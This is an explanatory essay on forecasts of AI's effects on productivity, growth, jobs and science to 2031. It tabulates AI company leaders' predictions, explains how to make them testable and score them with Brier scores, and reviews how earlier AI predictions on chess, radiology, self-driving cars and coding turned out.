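# Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, creativity and efficiency over the next five years, and how far to believe them

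## What is being forecast, and how to judge a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. The current wave began in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Since then, AI companies and economists have published many forecasts of AI's effects on output, incomes and science by about 2031. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from 0.1% to 30%. Much of that gap is real disagreement about the future, but some of it comes from using one word for several things or comparing a yearly rate with a ten-year total. A few definitions and a little arithmetic will remove that confusion.

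### The main terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures productivity in the United States, illustrates it in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* with two firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people, who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob employs two people, who dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob gets no more output for his total spending than Alice does.

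Carlos has two workers and an excavator, like Bob, but digs a mile and a half. Perhaps he schedules the work or trains his drivers better. Economists attribute his extra half-mile to total factor productivity (TFP). In national statistics, TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The difference between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because AI runs on expensive data centres. Like Bob, a firm that replaces eight clerks with software costing as much as eight clerks raises its labour productivity but not its TFP.

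Efficiency is how little time or money it takes to produce a given piece of work at a given quality. If a clerk used to write a letter in an hour and now writes an equally good one in forty minutes, efficiency has gone up. Whether productivity has also gone up depends on what the clerk does with the twenty minutes saved.

Creativity is the production of work that is both new and useful, as measured by judges' ratings or by results. A cook who serves a dish nobody has made before, and whose guests order it again, is creative in this sense. Following an old family recipe doesn't qualify because the dish isn't new, and throwing random ingredients into a pot doesn't qualify because novelty alone isn't enough.

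An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser. When asked about a trip, a chatbot suggests flights, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the booking form and puts the dates in a calendar. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, works this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026).

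Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Beyond that, definitions differ a good deal, so a forecast of "AGI by 2029" means very little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas of ability, including memory and reasoning, with exams adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago.

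Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. A pocket calculator, to use Musser's example, is already superhuman, but only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would outdo the best chemists and lawyers by about as much as a calculator outdoes a person with a pencil.

### A task, a firm, a country

Experiments on AI mostly measure single tasks, so their results should not be read as forecasts for the economy. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites call-centre operators who became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers who finished tasks almost 56% faster.

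If the call centre's operators resolve 14% more problems an hour, the same number of problems needs about 12% fewer hours. If operators' wages make up a tenth of the company's costs, the company saves 1.2% of its costs, less whatever it pays for the AI assistant, and only if it cuts hours or finds more customers to serve. The small size of such savings is probably one reason why more companies use AI than see an effect on their profits. Nearly 90% of companies regularly use AI somewhere in the business, according to McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold*, but only 37% of the survey's respondents credit it with any effect on operating profit.

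The gains of individual firms also don't simply add up to a gain for the country. If one shop's AI-written advertisements win customers from another shop, the first shop sells more but national output doesn't change. The effect of improving one kind of work also depends on its share of the economy. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite amount of it would make Americans just 2% richer, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones, an economist at Stanford, attributes this to "weak links". Production consists of many steps that depend on one another, and the steps that AI does not speed up, the bottlenecks, limit the overall gain. He notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026)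 reports another of his calculations, a purely illustrative one, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of everything that goes into production, and GDP (a country's total output) rises by 19%.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) contains a full conversion from task to country. It starts from experiments on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, projects how much better models will raise the gain, and multiplies three numbers:

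19.9% of tasks affected × 175.1% average gain on those tasks × 57% labour share of costs ≈ 20% over ten years

Work that goes nearly three times as fast thus raises the country's output by a fifth, or about 1.8% a year. Even this estimate looks too high, because Hulten's theorem, on which it is based, usually uses the saving in cost. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done saves 64% of the time, not 175%. Using 64% in the calculation reduces the total gain in output to about 7%.

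### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is how much larger output is at a given date than it would have been without AI. A growth rate is how much output rises each year. People often confuse the two, which can make a forecast seem much larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year without AI, roughly the growth rate of US income per person over the past 150 years. If AI makes the economy 8% more productive over five years, growth runs about 1.5 points higher for those five years (1.08^(1/5) ≈ 1.015) and then returns to 2%. The country keeps the 8% gain. Doubling income in 15 years is far more demanding, because it takes growth of 4.7% a year for all 15 years (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047).

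| Output, starting from 100 | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no AI effect | 110 | 122 | 135 |
| 2% growth plus a one-off 8% gain over five years | 119 | 132 | 145 |
| 3.5% growth that lasts | 119 | 141 | 168 |
| 4.7% growth that lasts | 126 | 159 | 200 |

After five years, a one-off gain and a lasting rise to 3.5% growth produce the same figure, 119, so output alone will not show by the end of 2031 which of the two has happened.

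How long AI could raise productivity growth depends on what kind of invention it turns out to be. Baily and colleagues compare three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while workplaces were installing it, but the extra growth stopped once they all had it. The electric dynamo kept growth up for longer because it led to new products and new factory layouts. The microscope also had a lasting effect because it made research more efficient. They see signs of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such inventions.

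Even careful writers confuse total gains with annual growth rates. AI Frontiers compares MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years with economist Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. But 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the annual rates differ by a factor of about 250. Ten years of 18% growth would make output more than five times as large.

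### What counts as a prediction

Korinek's 18% comes from a scenario, a worked-out "what if" to which he attaches no probability. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability. A goal is what somebody is trying to bring about, such as the mission in OpenAI's charter to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era." At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). It is hard to think of an observation that would prove such a slogan wrong. The same is true of the switch from "AI" to "superintelligence" that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla have begun to make on earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding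 AI as 'superintelligence'*.

A scenario can become a forecast if people assign it a probability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 and asked economists, AI-company staff and others how likely each one was. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% probability to either moderate or rapid progress. The researchers also collected conditional forecasts, which predict one thing assuming that another happens. The economists expected US growth of 3.5% a year if the rapid scenario came true, so quoting that figure without the condition misstates their forecast.

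For a prediction to be testable it has to state five things: the outcome, the date, the scope (which country, industry or group of people), the probability, and who will do the measuring. "AI will transform work soon" contains none of them. One testable version would be:

> There is a 30% chance that output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector will grow by at least 3% a year on average from 2027 to 2031, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

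The 30% is only an example. The 3% threshold is demanding, given a long-run average of 2.1%, and the sector covers about three-quarters of US output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes quarterly growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace had continued for a full year, so without the five-year average a forecaster could claim success after one lucky quarter.

The new version is still weak because it doesn't mention AI. Productivity could pass 3% for some other reason, or AI could add a full point while a recession cancels the gain. Nobody can measure the economy that would have existed without AI, so a forecaster has to choose between forecasting an outcome that an agency publishes and forecasting AI's contribution, which only a model can estimate.

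The word "could" also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", a claim that growth of 2% would not contradict.

### Scoring probabilities

Once a forecast carries a probability, anybody can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the probability as a number from 0 to 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. With many forecasts, take the average:

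Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a person who knows nothing and always says 50% will average 0.25, and a forecaster who cannot beat that has added no information. Brier's original formula counts the error twice, once for the event happening and once for it not happening, which doubles every score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Scores from two sources are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

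A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence against a forecaster, because even someone who is right to say 90% should be wrong one time in ten. Over a hundred such forecasts, with ten misses, they would average 0.09. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true only half the time would average 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

Ten forecasts can be enough to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If a forecaster's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time, five or more out of ten would fail only about once in 600 tries. This calculation assumes the ten questions are unrelated, but forecasts about AI from the same year are related. If technical progress stalls, most of them will fail together, and those failures should count as closer to one miss than to ten. This is why superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts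 in scored tournaments, deserve some attention even on subjects where they are not specialists.

### Ability and use

Economic forecasts about AI are what Karger and colleagues call "unavoidably, joint forecasts", because they predict both what AI will be able to do and how far and how fast people will use it. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and workers diffusion, and it can be slow. An article in AI Frontiers estimates that electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. It gives medical imaging as a present-day example. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to deal with device regulators, insurers' payment codes and the question of who pays when the software misses a tumour.

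The probabilities of the two parts multiply. If there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2029, and a 50% chance that, if it can, most employers will use it for that job by 2031, the chance of both is 30%. Someone who looks only at the technology will say 60%, which is twice as high, and think the estimate is cautious.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described AI's abilities, not its adoption, and counted an ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. When they broke down the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy, they found that more of it came from differing views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy than from differing views of how fast AI would improve.

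When a growth forecast fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was wrong about the technology or about its adoption. Two separate predictions are more useful, such as one about the longest job an AI agent will be able to finish unaided by 2029 and another about the share of firms that will hand such jobs to agents by 2031. If the first fails, the forecaster was wrong about the technology, whereas if only the second fails, the mistake was about employers, regulators or costs.

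## What AI companies predict for the years to 2031

The leaders of the big AI companies predict both what AI will be able to do and how much work people will hand over to it. Four men made most of the predictions still pending in December 2026: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Mustafa Suleyman, who is in charge of AI at Microsoft.

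The table lists their main predictions by deadline. Where the speaker gave a range, such as "one to five years", the deadline is the end of that range, counted from the month he spoke.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Stated odds | Who could score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of what software engineers do | January 2027 | "might" | Software firms, from their own records |
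| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates white-collar tasks | August 2027 | "will" | Anybody who finds a clear exception |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI makes discoveries that people cannot make alone | About September 2027 | "very plausible" | Scientists, if they can agree on "cannot" |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots do tasks in the real world | End of 2027 | "may" | Nobody, until he says which tasks |
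| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | OpenAI |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI", if current trends hold | June 2028 | "likely" | Outside testers, for parts of it |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | "could" | The Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 | 50% | Outside testers, given a definition |
| Altman, September 2025 | Models do things that people cannot | 2030 | "very surprised" if not | Anybody, but the bar is very low |
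| Amodei, January 2026 | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2031 | "will" | Nobody, until he defines "disrupt" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI cures most major diseases | September 2036, or 2031 at the earliest | "could" | Health agencies |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI does 30–40% of today's economic tasks | None | "can easily imagine" | Nobody, without a date |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Growth of 10–20% a year | None | Plausible | Statistical agencies, given a date |

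Hassabis's 50% is the only numerical probability in the table, so scores for the other forecasts depend on how their verbs are read. If Suleyman's "will" means 95% and Amodei's "might" means 30%, a wrong forecast would give Suleyman a Brier score of 0.90 and Amodei only 0.09. If Amodei's forecast came true, he could say that he had meant 70%.

### Software engineers and office workers

The earliest predicted date is a month away. At a panel in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end", according to the transcript in A Letter a Day. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model wrote. Soon afterwards he gave a longer estimate, telling Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that AI would manage end-to-end coding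 in "one or two years", though he added that he was making weaker claims than he believed.

Amodei also complained to Patel that people misunderstand his predictions about code, which he laid out as a spectrum. It starts with AI writing 90% of the lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". AI then writes all of them, next does 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and writing memos, and later does all the tasks engineers do today. The spectrum ends with employers needing 90% fewer engineers. A bank could let AI write every line of its software and still employ all its engineers to decide what the software should do and to find out why it failed. The Davos prediction is about tasks, so employment figures will not show in January whether it came true.

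OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains better evidence, from the company's own researchers and their coding agents. More than half of the tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and that agents completed successfully, needed at least one human intervention. An engineer who has to step in that often is still doing part of the job. The figures stop in July and the models have improved since then, but the figures make "most" look arguable and "all" unlikely.

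Suleyman's prediction is much easier to refute. In February 2026 he said that the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other white-collar workers "will be fully automated" in 12 to 18 months (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). Because he gave an outcome, a date and a scope, one routine task that accountants still have to do themselves in August 2027 would prove him wrong.

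In June, Suleyman told a podcast that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not to replace their roles. This looks more like a retreat from his February prediction than a clarification of it. Both could just about be true if an accountant kept the job while AI did all the accounts, but someone who gets help with a task still does some of it. The fair approach is to score the February prediction in August 2027 and note that he backed away from it fourteen months earlier.

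### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's most specific prediction is about its own work. In autumn 2025, it set targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described the automated researcher at the time as a system that could complete larger research projects autonomously.

OpenAI has kept the same date since then but changed its description of the goal. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in OpenAI's plan, *Built for broad benefit*, that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" by March 2028, in tandem with human researchers. In September, OpenAI described the goal as an automated researcher that can work under human supervision. The June version would probably come true if AI did a quarter of OpenAI's research alongside people, whereas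 the 2025 version requires an AI that can finish a large project by itself.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the intern target, but so far only OpenAI has judged whether it did, and it used its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). It counts a system as an intern if it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

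The choice of metric will matter even more in 2028. Altman and Pachocki can't have meant a "significant fraction" of running time, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. Measured that way, their forecast had already come true by mid-August, almost two years early. OpenAI's agents were then running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked, which is about three-quarters of the total (3.1 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 76%). High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. A better test for March 2028 would be whether agents choose the experiments as well as run them, and whether an outside evaluator agrees that they do.

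OpenAI says it wants such a system because it expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, and because it thinks people will need AI's help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki also predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". Anthropic makes a similar argument but doesn't commit to a date. Its *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the stages of AI development, which gives the year when AI builds and trains its own successors as "20XX?".

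### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Amodei avoids the term AGI and predicts "powerful AI", which he defines more fully than his rivals define their terms. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including jobs that take weeks. It would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and its owner could run millions of copies. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

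An outside tester could check several of these properties separately, and AI already has some of them. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the disarray among mathematicians that followed.

The date is harder to pin down. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if the scaling laws, the observation that AI gets predictably better at mental tasks as companies add computing power and training, held for "only a year or two longer". The predicted wait had not shortened in five months. One such slip is minor, but a forecaster who keeps moving the deadline can never be wrong,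 so the first forecast should still be judged against its original deadline of January 2028.

Amodei told Patel that he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years. About half of his doubt came from events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. The rest was about work whose quality is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. He was therefore least sure about the creative part of his definition.

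Hassabis, appearing with Amodei in Davos, gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, citing the difficulty of generating hypotheses. The host of the World Economic Forum's podcast introduced AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything", but that may not be exactly what Hassabis meant, and scoring his forecast would require his definition. A 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not AGI arrives, so neither outcome would count against him. His forecast does contradict Amodei's view that AI will probably surpass the best people by 2028, which implies a chance of AGI by 2030 well above 50%.

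Altman's prediction for 2030 has become stronger as news outlets have repeated it. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Taken literally, this is a very weak claim, since even pocket calculators do things that people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the remark under a much stronger headline, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. The article first appeared in September 2025 and ran again in June 2026, so a reader could easily mistake the prediction for a new one. By July, the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了"奇点"时代* (2026), was reporting that Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030.

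Altman told *Die Welt* that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30–40% of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future". He gave no date, and he didn't say whether he was measuring that share by number of tasks, hours or wages. A fair test of the figure would need a list of the tasks people did in 2025 and an agreed way of weighting them.

Altman's statements about the singularity cannot be scored. The word means a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control, but nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold, as Sanders notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that the singularity had more or less arrived, which ABC News also reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On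 6 December, however, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which puts it back in the future. In the December interview he also declined to make a confident prediction about 2029, which seems inconsistent with his "very surprised" remark about 2030.

Other leaders are no more precise. Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity and that AI would change the world 100 times as much as the Industrial Revolution, according to IT之家, which does not explain what the 100 measures. Jensen Huang dismissed talk of a singularity as speculation, even though he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. Elon Musk said in June that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future", a claim that no observation could contradict. Mark Zuckerberg's switch to the word "superintelligence" at Meta cannot be scored as a forecast either.

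### Jobs and growth

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The unemployment forecast is easy to check because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month, but a deep recession could push the rate to 10% even without AI.

Amodei has changed this prediction several times. In January 2026, he wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years" (quoted in Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This moved the far end of the range from May 2030 to January 2031. It may also have weakened the claim, because AI can disrupt a job by changing the work without eliminating the position. However, "wipe out" was Axios's paraphrase, not a direct quotation.

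In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his account. In June, Amodei wrote of "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, and said he had issued his warnings so that governments and firms could prepare. If a warning leads people to prevent the harm, it will look like a failed forecast, which is another reason to record what each prediction assumes about policy.

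Altman was blunter about his own mistake, saying in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off", Mousicos reports. Mousicos also writes that Amodei had predicted AI might wipe out all white-collar jobs, but the figure in the original interview was half of entry-level jobs.

Amodei softened his predictions about jobs in the same year that he reported AI speeding up. Both can be right if firms are slow to use the AI they can buy, but Anthropic's founders do not quite agree on how slow. Co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Amodei told Patel that it would spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. Large firms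 still need their lawyers and security teams to approve each tool.

Patel was sceptical of that explanation. He argued that firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, while an AI could read a company's files in minutes and start work. If firms still prefer people, the AI probably cannot do the whole job. Amodei's main evidence for rapid adoption is Anthropic's revenue, which grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He conceded that this pace cannot last. Three more years of tenfold growth would take revenue to about $10 trillion in 2028, roughly a third of US GDP. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, whereas Patel's objection was about what they get out of it.

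On economic growth, Amodei and Altman appear to contradict each other. In January 2026, Amodei considered sustained growth of 10–20% a year plausible (Ojha, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*). If that growth started in January 2027, output would be 61% to 149% larger by the end of 2031, compared with 10% larger at the usual 2% a year. Amodei gave no starting date, but "sustained" has to mean several years in a row, so growth would have to take off by about 2028 for anyone to confirm the prediction by 2031. Anthropic also published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes growth of 15% a year, but that figure is the most extreme of three scenarios, not a company forecast.

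Altman, by contrast, said in a December interview that AI is "massively deflationary" and that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life goes up a lot, as Sanders reports. For example, a town might buy 1,000 hours of legal advice a year at $300 an hour. If AI then offers equally good advice for $3 an hour and the town buys 10,000 hours, its spending falls from $300,000 to $30,000 even though it gets ten times as much advice.

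Growth forecasts, including Amodei's, normally refer to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes. Real GDP should rise in this town if statisticians notice the fall in price and treat the AI's advice as the same service. So Altman could be right about spending and Amodei about real output. But OpenAI's June plan names faster economic growth as one of its three main goals. If GDP may fall even when AI succeeds, Altman needs to say which statistic would show success.

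### Science, medicine and art

Altman expects the next generation of models to "invent things that were just impossible to invent or discover before", given enough computing power and some kind of data loop. His examples range from new video games and chips to possible space elevators and nanobots (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He called the order unpredictable but said that "the trend seems certain".

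"Impossible before" is a poor test, because nobody can prove that people would never have made a discovery without AI. For example, mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which is strong evidence that AI can now do what people had not done, but they might have proved it the next year without AI. A better prediction would list unsolved problems and specify how many of them AI will solve by a given date.

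Amodei does give dates for medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Only the start of that range falls before the end of 2031, and his own figures make a five-year timeline look unrealistic. He wrote in his June essay that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, so one that entered the process in September 2026 would come out in 2033 or 2034. Amodei knows this, and he wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some animal and human tests. His five-year figure therefore depends on new rules as well as new drugs, and most of the cures would have to come from drugs already in trials or win approval far faster than usual.

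Altman and Amodei have different expectations for creative work. In his 2025 essay, Altman predicted that many more people would be able to create software and art, but that experts who used the new tools would probably still be much better than novices. Amodei defines powerful AI as surpassing the most capable people at every task it can do on a computer. If it also writes extremely good novels, it's hard to see what advantage an experienced novelist would keep over a beginner with the same model. Altman gave no date for his prediction, but blind comparisons of books that experts and beginners write with AI could test it.

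### Slowing down on purpose

The people who make these predictions also help to decide whether they come true, and lately they have argued for delay. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A week later Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said he was not very confident that it would go well for people.

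The delays so far are short. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though that period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Landymore reports. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, computing time for models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

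None of these delays could explain a miss of a year or more, but an industry-wide agreement to slow down could. Amodei hopes that slowing down might allow "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. Powerful AI that would otherwise have arrived by June 2028 would then come in 2029 or 2030, and it would be unfair to count that delay as an error in his judgment of the technology.

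## How earlier predictions turned out

AI researchers have put dates on their predictions since the 1950s, and company leaders have done so for at least a decade. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can check how far off the predictions were.

A forecast that comes true late differs from one that never comes true, because people who relied on it still get what they expected, only later. The table compares the wait each forecaster predicted with the actual wait, as of December 2026.

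| Prediction | Promised wait | Actual wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | Late |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 20 years | 61 years so far | Not yet |
| Musk, 2015: fully self-driving Teslas | 2 years | At least 9½ years | Late |
| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists at reading scans | 5 years | Up to 10 years | Late |
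| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any person | 21 months | 33 months so far | Not yet |
| Altman, January 2025: agents change companies' output | 12 months | 12 months | On time, in coding |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI as a mid-level engineer | 12 months | About 16 months | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months | At least 10 months, at Anthropic | Late |
| Altman, June 2025: AI has novel insights | 18 months | At most 17 months | On time |
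| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | 11 months | 10 months | On time, by its own grading |

Three of the ten predictions came true on time, five came true late and two have not come true yet. Three in ten probably understates how often predictions come true on time, because people remember some famous predictions for having failed. The delays are more informative. Chess and self-driving cars took four to five times as long as promised, while most of the predictions made since 2024 came true within twice the promised time.

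### Chess, scans and cars

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by then. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell were right about both abilities, but almost thirty years too early.

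Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Chess turned out to be a poor guide to other work. Deep Blue could not even play draughts, and no machine in 2026 can do everything that a plumber or a nurse does. Lists of failed predictions often also include Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, whom *Life* magazine quoted in 1970 as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is fairer not to count it.

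Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI now reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but radiology is well paid and short of staff, and American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in 2025. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to surgeons and answer for mistakes. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

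Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Teslas would drive themselves completely in about two years. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee on board. Musk was less wrong about the technology in general, since Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

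A few famous cases can't show whether such errors are typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger collection of 257 statements about AI, going back to 1950, gathered by a research group called the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, calculated how far ahead it was when the prediction was made, and compared experts with non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the non-experts did, and the newer predictions were similar to the old ones that had already failed.

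The study is good evidence that expertise in AI did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive. It is weaker evidence that the predicted dates were wrong, because many of them were still in the future in 2012. Someone who predicted that year that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away meant 2027–2037, which no longer looks foolish. The collection also isn't a random sample, since bold predictions are more likely to be published. Converting a vague remark into a single year takes judgment too. Company leaders today give much shorter deadlines, often one to five years, so they will usually still be around to answer for a miss.

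### Who writes the code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant.

If he meant everybody's code, the prediction failed badly. DX, a company that measures programmers' productivity, asks developers how much of their code AI produced without major human rewriting. It found a share of 22% at 266 companies in the last quarter of 2025, just after the six months ran out. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the share had reached 51.9% at more than 400 companies by the second quarter of 2026. These are developers' own estimates, and DX treats them as the share of coding work that people hand to AI, not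 as a count of lines. Its figures for the first quarter of 2026 also vary, from 27.4% to the 34% in a later DX report, so the speed of the rise is uncertain. On any of these figures, the industry was far from 90% nine months after the deadline.

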